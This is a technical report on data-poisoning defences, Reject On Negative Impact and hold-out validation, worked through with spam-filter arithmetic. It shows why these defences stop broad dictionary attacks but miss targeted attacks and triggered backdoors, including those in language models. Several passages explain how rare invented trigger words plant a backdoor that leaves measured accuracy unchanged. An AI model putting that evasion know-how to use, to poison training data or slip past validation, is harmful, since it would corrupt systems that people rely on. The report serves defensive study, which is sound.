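# Reject On Negative Impact and hold-out validation as defences against data poisoning, and why they miss small triggered backdoors

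## Data poisoning, triggered backdoors and the two kinds of performance test

In a data poisoning attack, the attacker adds or alters some of a machine-learning model's training examples so that the trained model misbehaves in a way that suits the attacker. Two common defences rely on measuring performance. Reject On Negative Impact (RONI) trains a model with and without a given item and discards the item if including it lowers accuracy. Hold-out validation tests a finished model, or an update to one, on data kept out of training and accepts it only if it scores well enough. Both can stop an attack that damages a model broadly, but they can miss a backdoor, which is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular word, pattern or feature, known as the trigger.

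### Training, the hold-out set and accuracy

A spam filter makes a convenient example, partly because RONI began as a defence for one. The filter is a classifier: it takes an email and returns a label, spam or legitimate. Training is the step in which a program works out its labelling rule from examples that already carry labels. SpamBayes, a widely used open-source filter, builds its rule from word counts, and Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), give the formula. Its core reduces to this:

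score of a word = share of spam containing it ÷ (share of spam containing it + share of legitimate mail containing it)

Suppose the training set holds 100 spam and 100 legitimate messages. "Prize" occurs in 36 of the spam and 4 of the legitimate messages, so it scores 0.90. "Invoice" (30 and 10) scores 0.75, "meeting" (2 and 38) scores 0.05, and "scaffolding" (0 and 2) scores 0. A toy filter could average the scores of the words in a message, ignoring words without a score, and call the message spam if the average exceeds 0.5. The message "prize invoice" averages 0.83 and goes to the spam folder, while "scaffolding meeting" averages 0.03 and reaches the inbox. SpamBayes itself pulls the scores of rare words towards a prior value, combines scores with a significance test and has a third label, "unsure", but the toy filter is enough to show how poisoning works.

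The filter's accuracy on its training messages is a poor guide to how well it will handle new ones, because a model can fit quirks of its training examples that do not recur elsewhere. The owner therefore keeps some labelled messages out of training, as a hold-out set (also called a validation set), and counts how many of them the filter labels correctly. If the set contains 50 spam and 50 legitimate messages, and the filter lets through 2 spam messages and blocks 3 legitimate ones, its accuracy is 95%.

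### Three aims of poisoning

Attackers can often get poison into a training set easily. An organisation that retrains its spam filter every week on all incoming mail will train it on whatever an attacker sends. Developers of large language models gather much of their data from the public web, and Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) point out in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that outsiders can manipulate it. In their survey *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) sort poisoning by the attacker's aim into indiscriminate, targeted and backdoor attacks.

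An indiscriminate attack is meant to cause errors on a wide range of inputs. In the dictionary attack of Nelson and colleagues, for example, the attacker sends emails that contain an entire English dictionary, the user correctly labels them as spam, and the filter retrains. Ten such messages would raise the toy filter's score for "meeting" from 0.05 to 0.22. The score for "scaffolding" would rise from 0 to 0.82, because the word appears in too few legitimate emails to offset ten new spam messages. The harmless "scaffolding meeting" would then average 0.52 and go to the spam folder, as would other legitimate mail with unusual words in it. If enough legitimate mail is lost this way, the user switches the filter off.

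A targeted attack is meant to cause an error on one chosen input or kind of input. In the focused attack, from the same work, a contractor who wants a rival's bid to go missing guesses words that the bid will contain and sends spam containing them. If the ten poison messages contain only "scaffolding" and "meeting", the scores for these two words rise exactly as before and the bid lands in the spam folder. But the score for "prize" falls only from 0.90 to 0.89, and the filter still sorts nearly all other mail as it did before. The rival writes and sends the bid in the ordinary way. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) cites a targeted attack on speech recognition with an even narrower intended error, limited to one person's utterance of one digit.

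A backdoor attack plants a response to a trigger. Suppose the attacker gets ten messages into the training set with the label "legitimate", each consisting of two invented words, "vrelk" and "osmune". Both words now score 0. "Prize invoice" still averages 0.84 and goes to the spam folder, but "prize invoice vrelk osmune" averages 0.42 and reaches the inbox. The attacker can add the same two words to other spam as well, though a longer message with many high-scoring words would need more of them. (Nelson and colleagues did not allow their attacker to plant messages labelled as legitimate, but noted that doing so could enable more powerful attacks that put spam in the inbox.)

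Neural networks can learn a much more specific rule than this. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, trained a street-sign classifier that classified stop signs as speed-limit signs when they had a particular sticker on them. In a language model, the trigger can be a phrase, and the planted behaviour can be almost anything the model can produce. One of the backdoors that Souly and colleagues studied makes a model switch from English to German, which is harmless and easy to measure.

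Targeted attacks and triggered backdoors are easy to confuse because both leave most of the model's behaviour unchanged. A targeted attack changes only the training data, whereas a backdoor also needs a trigger in the input at the time of use. Goldblum and colleagues make this their main distinction between attacks. In the focused attack, the input that fails is a message somebody was going to send anyway, and the attacker had to know something about it in advance. Cinà and colleagues observe that an attack designed for specific inputs should not be expected to work on others, even others of the same class. A backdoor attacker need not choose the victim input beforehand, and can put the trigger on next month's spam or on a stop sign that nobody had photographed when the model was trained.

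The early experiments with RONI on SpamBayes used a targeted attack with no trigger, whereas much of the later work on held-out accuracy concerns triggered backdoors. Results for one kind of attack are therefore only suggestive evidence about the other.

There are intermediate cases. Some attacks target a whole subpopulation, such as all inputs that share a few features, and some triggers are ordinary objects. Researchers have backdoored face-recognition systems using sunglasses and earrings as triggers, and people also wear sunglasses with no intention of attacking a system. The sunglasses are a trigger because the model learned from the poisoned data to respond to them, whoever wears them.

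Gu and colleagues call a backdoor "targeted" when the attacker chooses which wrong label the model outputs, so their "targeted backdoor" still needs its trigger. In this report, a "targeted attack" is always one without a trigger.

### The Berkeley classification

A scheme that predates neural-network backdoors still shapes how people discuss these attacks. It comes from *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010), which sorts attacks along three axes.

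The axis of influence separates causative attacks, which alter the training data, from exploratory ones, which leave training alone and exploit mistakes the model already makes. Swapping telltale spam words for synonyms is an exploratory attack. The axis of security violation separates integrity attacks, in which harmful input gets through, from availability attacks, in which the system blocks harmless input. Specificity runs from targeted attacks on a particular input to indiscriminate attacks on a broad class. The axes are independent, which gives eight combinations, though the Berkeley group describe each axis, especially specificity, as a spectrum.

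All data poisoning is causative. The dictionary attack is an indiscriminate availability attack, since it blocks all kinds of legitimate mail, and the focused attack is a targeted availability attack. Targeted poisoning can also violate integrity. Barreno and colleagues imagine a spammer who plans to advertise watches and first sends the filter an innocent message with the same words in a different order. A filter that only counts words treats the two messages the same, so it learns to pass the advertisement.

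The toy backdoor is a causative attack, and it violates integrity because it lets spam in. A backdoor could also violate availability if its trigger made the filter block good mail. The attack still counts as causative even though the attacker adds the trigger later, because the formal model in the 2010 paper lets a causative attacker choose the inputs at the time of use as well as the training data. A backdoor is harder to classify by specificity. It is broad because a great many different messages can carry the trigger, but narrow because messages without the trigger are safe. The US standards agency NIST (2025) treats backdoor and targeted poisoning as separate classes but describes both as integrity violations on a small set of samples.

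The meanings of "integrity" and "availability" have also changed. The Berkeley group distinguishes them by the direction of the error. For Cinà and colleagues, an availability violation disrupts the system's normal operation, while an integrity violation leaves it intact but lets something malicious through. Targeted poisoning is an integrity violation under the newer definitions, but the papers that introduced the focused attack, the standard early example of targeted poisoning, classify it as an availability attack, so it is safer to go by an attack's aim than by either term.

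### Attack success rate and clean accuracy

Researchers describe a backdoored model with two numbers. Clean accuracy is the share of trigger-free inputs that the model handles correctly. Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (2026) uses attack success rate to measure the backdoor's strength and clean accuracy to measure its stealthiness.

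The table gives invented but consistent figures for a spam filter and its 100 hold-out messages. The clean control is a filter trained the same way but without the poison.

| Measure | Inputs counted | Clean control | Backdoored filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 100 hold-out messages, no trigger | 95 labelled correctly (95%) | 95 labelled correctly (95%) |
| Attack success rate | The 50 spam messages among them, trigger added | 2 reach the inbox (4%) | 49 reach the inbox (98%) |

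The backdoored filter's two high scores are compatible because they come from different sets of messages. The 95% was measured only on messages without the trigger, and the 98% only on messages with it.

The second row counts only spam, following the definition of attack success rate in *Low-ASR Backdoors* (2026), which excludes inputs that already belong to the class the attacker wants. Legitimate mail goes to the inbox anyway, so counting the 50 legitimate messages too would give the clean control an apparent attack success rate of 49%, even though it has no backdoor. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) computes both measures on the backdoored model and a corresponding clean one, using the same triggered samples, so that the difference isolates the backdoor's effect. Here that effect is 94 percentage points, because two of the spam messages would have reached the inbox without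 the backdoor.

For models that write text, there may be no correct label to compare with, so the definitions change slightly. In the language-switching experiment of Souly and colleagues, clean accuracy is the percentage of outputs generated without the trigger in which the model does not switch language. A perfect score means that the backdoor never activates without the trigger, though the text may still be poor. They also measure near-trigger accuracy, the percentage of inputs with a similar but distinct trigger on which the model does not switch, to check how specific the backdoor is to its trigger.

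For a targeted attack, the measure comparable to attack success rate is the share of chosen targets that the model gets wrong. Attack success rate itself doesn't directly apply, because a targeted attack has no triggered inputs to count.

### The two tests and their shared assumption

RONI judges single training items. The defender trains one model on a small trusted sample, the base set, and a second on the same sample plus one candidate item, then compares their errors on a hold-out set. If the candidate makes the results substantially worse, the defender discards it. (NIST expands the acronym as "Region of Non-Interest", but the paper that introduced the method calls it Reject On Negative Impact.)

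A validation gate accepts or rejects a whole model or update. In the simplest form, described by Gu and colleagues, a user who has paid an outside firm to train a model measures its accuracy on a private hold-out set and accepts the model only if the accuracy reaches a target. The user doesn't need access to the data the firm actually trained on, whereas RONI requires both the individual training items and the means to retrain.

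The two methods are closely related. *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2019) applies the idea of RONI to federated learning, where many participants train local models on their own data and a server combines them. In this version, the server removes the local models that most increase the error rate on a validation set.

Write A for accuracy on the hold-out set, T for the base set and q for the candidate item. RONI rejects q when A(model trained on T) − A(model trained on T and q) exceeds a threshold. The hold-out gate rejects a model when A(model) falls below a target. Because both decisions depend on A, both assume that poison lowers measured performance. Nelson and colleagues state this assumption in their case for RONI, arguing that each attack email contributes to the degradation of the filter, so a defender who can measure the effect of each email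 can remove the harmful ones. This requires both that the poison makes the model commit errors and that enough of those errors fall on messages in the hold-out set to change the error count.

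## Running Reject On Negative Impact on individual training items

Nelson and colleagues tested RONI in 2008 against the dictionary attack and the focused attack. It stopped every dictionary attack message but could not pick out the focused attack messages.

### The procedure

The candidate q is one email with its label. To judge it:

1. Draw two random samples from the emails already available for training: a base set T of 20 messages and a validation set V of 50, each half spam.
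2. Train one filter on T and another on T plus q.
3. Run both filters on V and count the errors each one makes.
4. Subtract the error count without q from the error count with q.
5. Repeat steps 1 to 4 with fresh samples until there are five differences, and average them.
6. Discard q if the average shows a large rise in errors. Otherwise keep it for training.

If E(S, V) is the number of errors that a filter trained on S makes on V, step 5 calculates

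negative impact of q = (1/5) × Σ [E(Tᵢ + q, Vᵢ) − E(Tᵢ, Vᵢ)], summed over i = 1 to 5

SpamBayes gives each message a score between 0 and 1 and by default labels it legitimate up to 0.15, spam above 0.9 and "unsure" in between. A legitimate email labelled "unsure" is nearly as bad for the user as one labelled spam, since somebody has to go looking for it. The 2008 results therefore report how many legitimate validation messages change from "legitimate" to either "unsure" or "spam".

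The base set is small enough that the effect of a single email can be measured. The candidate is nearly 5% of the 21 training messages. It would be only 0.01% of a 10,000-message inbox, where training with or without it would rarely change a single label. But non-attack emails also have large effects on so small a filter, so the defender has to distinguish the large harm done by an attack email from the fairly large harm an ordinary one can do. The procedure also assumes that the 70 sampled messages are clean.

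### The two attacks

Nelson and colleagues derive the dictionary and focused attacks from one problem, which is to find the attack message that would most raise the expected spam score of the victim's next legitimate email. They represent what the attacker knows about that email as a probability for each word that might appear in it. In SpamBayes, adding a word to the attack message does not change the score of any other word, and a higher word score generally means a higher message score, so the attacker should include every word the email might contain. If the attacker knows nothing about the email, that means every word in the language, which is the dictionary attack. The focused attack includes only the email's own words, because the attacker already knows what they are.

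The experiments used a public collection of 92,189 emails built around the Enron corpus. The attacker could write any message body but could not freely choose the headers. One dictionary attack used the 98,568 words of the Aspell spelling dictionary, and another used the 90,000 most frequent words in a collection of Usenet newsgroup posts. Adding 101 emails from the Usenet attack to an inbox of 10,000 (about 1%) made the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate mail.

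Blaine Nelson repeated the experiment for his doctoral thesis, *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* (2010), and reported 37% for the same Usenet list, 18% for Aspell and 96% for a simulated "optimal" attack containing every possible token (a word or other string that the filter counts). The Usenet list does better than the Aspell dictionary because it contains the slang and misspellings that people use. Its 25,000 most frequent words alone gave 19%, slightly more than all of Aspell.

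When the Aspell messages made up 2% of the inbox, they contained seven times as many tokens as all the original mail combined. In *interesting paper*, a post to the SpamBayes mailing list about the Berkeley work, Mason (2008) suggested limiting the number of tokens the filter trains on per message. Nelson doubts that size limits would be enough, because an attacker can split the dictionary across more, smaller emails. Splitting it would also reduce the per-email harm that RONI measures.

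The 2008 experiments tested the focused attack on 20 randomly chosen legitimate emails, with the attacker guessing a fraction of each target's words. With 300 attack emails and 30% of the words guessed, the filter changed its label for 60% of the targets. The attack was more effective in the thesis, which used only targets of more than 100 tokens and fixed the share of words the attacker knew. When the attacker knew half the words, 101 attack emails in an inbox of 10,000 were enough to get the target misclassified more than 90% of the time.

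### The 2008 test

Nelson and colleagues ran RONI on 120 ordinary spam messages and on 15 repetitions of each of seven variants of the dictionary attack. RONI identified every attack message and flagged none of the ordinary ones. Each attack message reduced the number of legitimate validation messages the filter classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average, while no ordinary spam message reduced it by more than 4.4.

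With about 25 legitimate messages in each validation set, those figures come to 27% and 18%. The gap is moderate, and the second figure means that one ordinary spam message could make the small filter lose almost a fifth of the legitimate mail. The perfect score also depends partly on hindsight. Any threshold between 4.4 and 6.8 separates the two groups, but the experimenters could see both groups before they said that a simple threshold would work. A defender has to set the threshold without knowing how much harm the next attack will do. The paper calls these experiments preliminary and small.

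RONI failed against focused-attack emails because it could not tell them from ordinary ones. The paper's explanation is that a dictionary attack affects email broadly, including the email the defender already holds, whereas a focused attack targets a message that has not arrived yet, so its effects may not show up in the existing data. Averaging over more samples from the same pool would not solve this, since the pool may not contain anything like the targeted message.

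### Working through the word scores

The SpamBayes formulas are simple enough to follow one email through the test. SpamBayes takes the raw word score given earlier, here called P, and pulls it towards a neutral value:

f = (s × x + n × P) ÷ (s + n)

Here n is the number of training messages that contain the word, x is the score for a word not seen in training, and s is the weight of that prior score, measured in messages. Without this smoothing, a word seen once in spam and never in legitimate mail would score 1, and that single observation could determine how the filter classifies any later message containing the word.

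In a base set of 10 legitimate and 10 spam messages, with s = 1 and x = 0.5, a word that occurs in four legitimate messages and no spam has P = 0, so f = 0.5 ÷ 5 = 0.10. If one attack email that contains the word and is labelled as spam joins the set, the word occurs in 1 of 11 spam messages and 4 of 10 legitimate ones, so P = 0.091 ÷ (0.091 + 0.4) = 0.185. The word now occurs in five messages, so f = (0.5 + 5 × 0.185) ÷ 6 = 0.24. The table gives the same calculation for other words.

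| Where the word occurs in the base set | Does the attack email contain it? | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 legitimate messages | Yes | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| 1 legitimate message | Yes | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| No messages | Yes | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 1 legitimate and 4 spam messages | No | 0.75 | 0.74 |

The values for rare words change most. The last row shows a small side effect. The attack email increases the total number of spam messages, so a word it does not contain now appears in a slightly smaller share of spam.

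(The thesis gives s = 1 as the default, but the software used a smaller value. Peters (2003), in *Give up on experimental_ham_spam_imbalance_adjustment?*, a message from one of the SpamBayes developers, puts it at 0.45. With that value the word in the first row would go from 0.05 to 0.21 and the unseen word from 0.50 to 0.84, so a single email would have somewhat more influence than in the table.)

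SpamBayes scores a whole message by pooling its word scores with Fisher's method, a standard way of combining independent significance tests. It ignores words with near-neutral scores, between 0.4 and 0.6, and gives unknown words a score of 0.5 by default, so gibberish has no effect on the result (Peters, 2003, *Back to language issue (long)*).

This rule largely explains why one dictionary email does so much damage. Suppose a legitimate validation message has three words of the kind in the first row and six that the base set does not contain. Before the attack, the filter ignores the six unknown words and gives the message a score of 0.02, which is safely legitimate. After the filter trains on one dictionary email, the three familiar words score 0.24 each, and the other six now count, at 0.75 each. The message's score rises to 0.70, which makes it "unsure". A base set of 20 emails covers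 very little vocabulary, so many validation messages are vulnerable to this. Ordinary spam also contains many everyday words that the base set lacks, which is probably why it too can stop the filter from classifying several legitimate messages as legitimate.

Now suppose the candidate is an email that contains only two invented trigger words, "vrelk" and "osmune", again labelled as spam. Both words' scores rise from 0.50 to 0.75, as the unseen words' scores did in the dictionary attack. But no validation message contains either word, so the validation set can change only through the side effect in the last row of the table. With these numbers, that effect moves any word's score by at most about 0.024. Unless a message was already borderline, every label stays the same and the measured negative impact is zero, which is lower than that of much of the ordinary spam in the 2008 test.

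The trigger still works. A legitimate message with three words at 0.10 scores 0.02, but adding the two trigger words raises its score to 0.17, just inside the "unsure" range. If the attacker can get the poison labelled as legitimate, the trigger words' scores instead fall to 0.25, and adding them to a spam message with three words at 0.90 lowers its score from 0.98 to 0.83. That also makes the message "unsure", and some email programs leave unsure messages in the inbox. One poisoned email in a base set of 20 has planted a weak backdoor without the test measuring any effect.

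The example also shows how a backdoor attacker avoids a trade-off that the dictionary attacker faces. Nelson notes that rare words have the easiest scores to shift but are also the least likely to appear in the mail the attacker wants to block, so much of a dictionary attack is wasted on words that never matter. A backdoor attacker plans to insert the trigger personally, and so can choose the rarest word there is. Its rarity makes its score easy to shift and keeps it out of the validation set.

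A balanced base set can also misjudge how much training on an email would affect the filter in a real inbox. Peters describes a filter trained on 30,000 legitimate messages and only 100 spam. The word "fudge" appears in 100 of the legitimate messages and scores about 0.002. One spam message containing it raises the score to 0.75, because one in 100 spam messages is a larger share than 100 in 30,000 legitimate ones. In the balanced base set above, a word from four legitimate messages rose only to 0.24.

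### The larger experiment of 2010

Barreno and colleagues enlarged the experiment, using inboxes of about 1,000 messages, half of them spam. They replaced the 20-message base sets with sets of 100, each paired with 100 validation messages. Each trial of RONI used three such pairs, and they ran five trials on each of 20 divisions of the data. They also measured the effect on legitimate mail and spam separately, so that RONI could reject a candidate for harming either.

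The threshold no longer depended on having seen the attack. In each trial they set aside 25 legitimate and 25 spam messages from the original inbox and measured the impact of each in the same way as for a candidate. They then rejected any candidate whose effect on accuracy lay more than three standard deviations below the median of these 50. (Later work on RONI sets the threshold in other ways and cuts the amount of retraining.)

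With this rule RONI no longer avoided false alarms, and it rejected 2.8% of ordinary legitimate candidates and 3.1% of ordinary spam. If the impacts of ordinary emails followed a bell curve, a cutoff at three standard deviations would reject only about 0.1% on each measure, so either harmless emails have extreme effects fairly often or 50 messages are too few to set the cutoff accurately. Removing the rejected messages from the 1,000 training candidates lowered the filter's accuracy on legitimate mail from 97% to 95% but raised its accuracy on spam from 80% to 87%. Some ordinary emails apparently harm the filter more than they help it.

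RONI again rejected every dictionary email, each of which was more than five standard deviations from the median. It missed most focused-attack emails, removing 7% of them when the attacker had guessed a tenth of the target's words and 25% when the attacker had guessed all of the words. The table shows how this filtering affected the mail the attacks were trying to block when attack emails made up 1% of the inbox.

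| Attack | Mail counted | Labelled legitimate without RONI | Labelled legitimate with RONI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | All legitimate test mail | 97% | 95% |
| Dictionary, Aspell | All legitimate test mail | 66% | 95% |
| Dictionary, Usenet | All legitimate test mail | 47% | 95% |
| Dictionary, every token | All legitimate test mail | 4.6% | 95% |
| Focused, 10% of words guessed | The target email | 78% | 79% |
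| Focused, 30% guessed | The target email | 30% | 36% |
| Focused, 50% guessed | The target email | 5.8% | 19% |
| Focused, 90% guessed | The target email | 0% | 20% |
| Focused, 100% guessed | The target email | 0% | 21% |

Under the dictionary attacks, the filter with RONI does exactly as well as it would with RONI and no attack. RONI is less effective against the focused attacks, where the best-informed attacker still blocks about four targets in five. One per cent of 1,000 messages is ten emails, so if RONI removes a quarter of them, seven or eight remain in the training set.

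The rise from 7% to 25% fits the word-based explanation. An attack email that contains more of the target's vocabulary also contains more words that the target shares with other mail, and those words occur in the validation set. RONI therefore detects a focused attack by its effect on other messages. An attacker who used only the target's distinctive words ought to be harder to detect, although the attack would also be somewhat weaker. A trigger made of invented words has no such effect on other messages.

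### Cost

RONI takes a lot of computation even for a filter that trains by counting words. In the 2010 experiments it increased training time by two orders of magnitude, though Barreno and colleagues had not optimised the code or run the tests in parallel. Müller, Roschmann and Böttinger (2021) also object, in *Defending Against Adversarial Denial-of-Service Data Poisoning Attacks*, that a data set of 1,000 items requires fitting the model 1,000 times. Repeated sampling multiplies that number.

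RONI may also prevent the filter from learning new types of spam. When a user correctly labels a new type, it may look unlike any earlier spam and rather like some legitimate mail, so training on it could raise the error count on old messages. RONI might then reject the examples that would help the filter most. Barreno and colleagues raise this possibility but say it is hard to quantify.

Whether RONI is worth using depends partly on how likely the attacks are. Mason had not seen spammers use dictionary-style poisoning in the four years since an earlier report described something very similar, though he thought RONI might be worth implementing against the less targeted form of poisoning. Two years later, Nelson printed several emails his colleagues had received that contained long strings of unusual words and advertised nothing. He suspected that some were attacks on their filters, but they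 did not arrive in the numbers needed to poison a large commercial service.

### Pseudospam

The third attack in the thesis, which Nelson calls a pseudospam attack, is much closer to a backdoor than the other two because the email headers act as a trigger. The spammer first sends messages with harmless text, taken for instance from newspaper articles or ordinary email, under the headers that the real advertisements will later carry. Users may well accept these messages as legitimate, or not bother to correct the filter when it does. The filter then comes to associate those headers with legitimate mail, and the spammer sends the advertisements.

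In the experiment, SpamBayes misclassified about 10% of the spammer's advertisements before the attack, counting "unsure" as a misclassification. When pseudospam made up 1% of a 10,000-message inbox, the filter misclassified more than 80% of them. The attack hardly affected other mail, because other spam generally lacks the same header fields.

Nelson's RONI results cover the dictionary and focused attacks but not the pseudospam attack. Based on how the filter scores words, RONI would probably do badly against it. A pseudospam message trains the filter to treat some ordinary words as legitimate, which is mostly correct, and to treat one sender's headers as legitimate, which is wrong. A validation set drawn from past mail can reveal that error only if it already contains spam with those headers.

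## Choosing the trusted data, the threshold and the unit of removal

In the Berkeley experiments, the base and validation sets came from mail the experimenters knew contained no attack messages. A defender working with real data first has to find such a sample, then decide how large the base set should be, how much negative impact to tolerate, and whether to judge items one at a time or in groups.

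### Trusted data

Poison in the base set makes further poison look harmless. In the 20-message example above, one dictionary email turned a legitimate validation message "unsure". If the base set already contains one such email, the message is "unsure" before the candidate joins. A second dictionary email then raises the scores of the message's unfamiliar words only from 0.75 to 0.83 and causes no new error. When many of the vulnerable messages already count as errors, RONI measures little further harm and may keep the candidate.

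Poison in the hold-out set can make the wrong model score higher. Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues (2017) show this with a small simulation in *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models*. They generated 200 legitimate points with a single feature x, for which the correct boundary between the two classes is x = 0. They then added wrongly labelled points at x = 1 and x = 10 and split the mixture at random into a training half and an evaluation half. The poison shifted the learned boundary to 2.84. Removing it from the training half brought the boundary back to −0.20, close to the correct value, but measured accuracy fell from 82% to 78%. The poison at x = 1 was still in the evaluation half with its wrong labels, so the corrected model's correct predictions for those points were counted as errors. Removing the poison from both halves raised accuracy from 82% to 93%.

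Many defences against poisoning assume the defender has a clean sample, as *How to Sift Out a Clean Data Subset* (2022) points out, and they need that sample to contain almost no poisoned examples. Some train a backdoored model further on clean examples so that it forgets the trigger, but poisoned examples that slip into the sample can reinforce the trigger more than the clean ones weaken it.

Defenders can get trusted data by checking a sample by hand or by using a source the attacker cannot reach. Checking by hand costs money, and there may not be time for it if the system retrains continuously. A contaminated hold-out set is hard to notice because the accuracy figures look normal. Reading some of the rejected items probably helps, because if most are correctly labelled, either the threshold is too strict or the hold-out set contains poison.

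There is a version of RONI that does without a clean set. Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, implemented it, following a suggestion in a master's thesis by Udam Saini, one of Nelson's co-authors on the 2008 paper. In outline:

1. Choose a series of thresholds, from lenient to strict.
2. Go through the training items in random order and measure the negative impact of each, using samples of the training set itself.
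3. Discard any item whose impact exceeds the current threshold, and leave it out of all later samples.
4. Move to the next threshold and repeat with the items that remain.

In the first round the samples still contain poison, so only very large effects are worth acting on. Suciu and colleagues found that the threshold then had to be lowered each round, because the remaining poison had less impact as the training set became cleaner. The method still needs clean data to outweigh poison in the samples. Otherwise clean items may raise the error count and be discarded in the first round. The published test used StingRay, an attack designed to keep the negative impact of each item low, so it doesn't show how well the variant handles crude poison.

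### The size of the base set

The base set must be small enough for one item to change the model and large enough for the model to work. The table repeats the earlier SpamBayes calculation for larger base sets. The candidate is an attack email containing the word in the last column, which occurs in 40% of the legitimate messages and none of the spam.

| Messages in the base set | Candidate's share after it joins | Score of the word, before and after |
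|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4.8% | 0.10 to 0.24 |
| 100 | 1.0% | 0.02 to 0.07 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.002 to 0.007 |

With a base set of 1,000 messages, the attack email hardly changes the score of a familiar word. The score of a word missing from the base set still goes from 0.50 to 0.75, whatever the set's size, but a larger set is missing fewer ordinary words. An invented trigger word is missing from a base set of any size, and from the validation set too. Changing the size of the base set therefore changes how sensitive RONI is to a dictionary attack, but does not help it find the trigger.

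A base set can also be too small for the model to work. Suciu and colleagues had this problem with Drebin, a malware detector for Android apps that uses 545,333 features. RONI often failed to find subsets of the data on which the detector predicted correctly, and the run timed out. The size of the base set is even harder to choose for neural networks, since a network trained on 20 images is close to useless, while adding one image to a training set of 50,000 barely changes the network.

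### The threshold

A threshold that wrongly rejects 1% of clean items would discard 100 out of 10,000. If the data also contain 50 poisoned items and the test catches every one, two-thirds of the discarded items are clean. At the false-alarm rate of about 3% in the 2010 experiments, the test would discard 300 clean items. The iterative variant discards more clean items with each additional round, and five rounds that each reject 1% of them would discard about 490 if the errors were independent. The discarded clean items are also likely to be unusual, because items that change a small model a great deal tend to be, and the model may need unusual examples.

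Calibrating the threshold on clean items, as in the 2010 experiments, gives the defender some idea of the false-alarm rate in advance. In a follow-up, *Detecting Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning in IoT Environments*, Baracaldo's group rejected anything more than one standard deviation worse than the mean of 20 calibration trials. If the impacts of clean items followed a bell curve, that would reject about 16% of them. The group notes that a user can move the threshold to catch more poison or to discard less clean data.

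*Dancing in the Dark* (2018) found the same trade-off when it applied RONI in TorMentor, a system in which participants who do not trust one another train a model together. The experiments tested thresholds between 0.5% and 5%, with four of the eight participants sending poison. Lower thresholds removed the attackers sooner and let the model recover, but the paper warns that too low a threshold increases the effect of false positives. A lenient threshold may only delay a participant's removal in such a system, because each participant sends many updates, whereas a training item that passes RONI stays in the data.

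*Trim*, a different filter for models that predict a number, requires the defender to estimate what share of the data is poison. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (2020) tested it on three data sets with 4% poison. The error on test data rose both when the estimate was too low, because poison stayed in, and when it was too high, because *Trim* also removed legitimate points. The paper therefore proposes an automatic search for the best estimate.

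Tuning the threshold for hold-out accuracy makes sense when the poison causes errors on the hold-out set. With a triggered backdoor, discarding clean data lowers hold-out accuracy but keeping the poison does not, so tuning will favour a threshold that is too lenient.

Lowering the threshold below the point that looks best catches some subtler poison. When Suciu and colleagues lowered it on Drebin, the number of poisoned items RONI detected and the number of false alarms both rose roughly linearly. They consider it difficult to set the thresholds by hand because the attacker can respond by making items with even less negative impact.

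### Removing groups that share a source

An attacker who needs many poisoned items will often have to send them through a few accounts or devices. Baracaldo and colleagues therefore judge the items from each source together. Their method uses provenance data, which record where an item came from and what happened to it afterwards. The defender picks one kind of record, such as the identity of a sensor, and groups all items with the same value.

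If the defender has some trusted data, the procedure in the 2017 paper is as follows:

1. Train one model on all the untrusted data.
2. Train a second model on the same data without one group.
3. Test both on the trusted data.
4. If the second model is more accurate, discard the group permanently.
5. Repeat for the next group.

Unlike RONI, this method starts from the full data set and removes data from it. When there are very many sources, removing one may again make no visible difference, so the follow-up suggests drawing 10 to 20 groups at random and training with and without the candidate group. One group added to 20 others of the same size makes up 4.8% of the data, the same share as one email added to the 20-message base set.

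The 2017 experiments simulated devices that supply data to a support vector machine, a classifier trained to separate two classes by the widest possible gap. The table shows some results for a synthetic data set. "Calibrated RONI" is the later version from Nelson's thesis, and "perfect detection" means training on only the clean data.

| Points per device | Devices compromised | No defence | Calibrated RONI | Provenance method | Perfect detection |
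|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 68% | 73% | 80% | 87% |
| 10 | 30% | 50% | 50% | 66% | 89% |
| 50 | 10% | 86% | 89% | 83% | 93% |
| 50 | 30% | 50% | 51% | 73% | 93% |
| 70 | 10% | 88% | 90% | 88% | 93% |
| 70 | 30% | 51% | 52% | 73% | 93% |

With 30% of the devices compromised, the undefended model does little better than guessing. RONI hardly helps, while the provenance method recovers about half of the lost accuracy. The third row shows the risk of large groups. With 50 points per device and 10% of the devices compromised, the provenance method leaves the model worse off than no defence at all. This version has no threshold, so it discards a device's data if accuracy improves at all without it, and each mistake removes everything an honest device supplied. Baracaldo and colleagues conclude that the number of points per group needs to be chosen carefully. They added the calibrated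 threshold in the follow-up, where the method generally outperformed RONI and still improved the model when 70% of the devices were compromised.

The amount of trusted data matters too. In another experiment on the synthetic data, with 2 of 12 devices compromised, the provenance method needed at least 120 trusted points to do better than no defence and came close to perfect detection at 280. On a second task, telling handwritten fours from zeros, the provenance method needed 90 trusted points for a large improvement, while RONI needed 120. But that task had only 120 training points, so the defender could have trained on the trusted data alone. The simulations also favour grouping because each device sent either all poison or all clean data, whereas a real attacker could mix the two.

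All of these experiments used attacks meant to reduce overall accuracy. Grouping helps against such attacks because many small losses add up to a detectable one. It does not help in this way against backdoor poison that leaves accuracy on trigger-free data unchanged, because the group's combined effect is also close to zero.

If none of the data are trusted, the method randomly divides each group between a training set and an evaluation set. It then trains one model with the group's training items and one without them, and tests both on the evaluation set with that group's items removed, so that a compromised source cannot influence the test of its own data. This change raised accuracy to 93% in the simulation described earlier. It depends on the records to identify which evaluation items came from the same source. In the follow-up's test on handwritten digits, this version improved the model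 when less than 25% of the data was poison, but at 25% or more it did no better than no defence.

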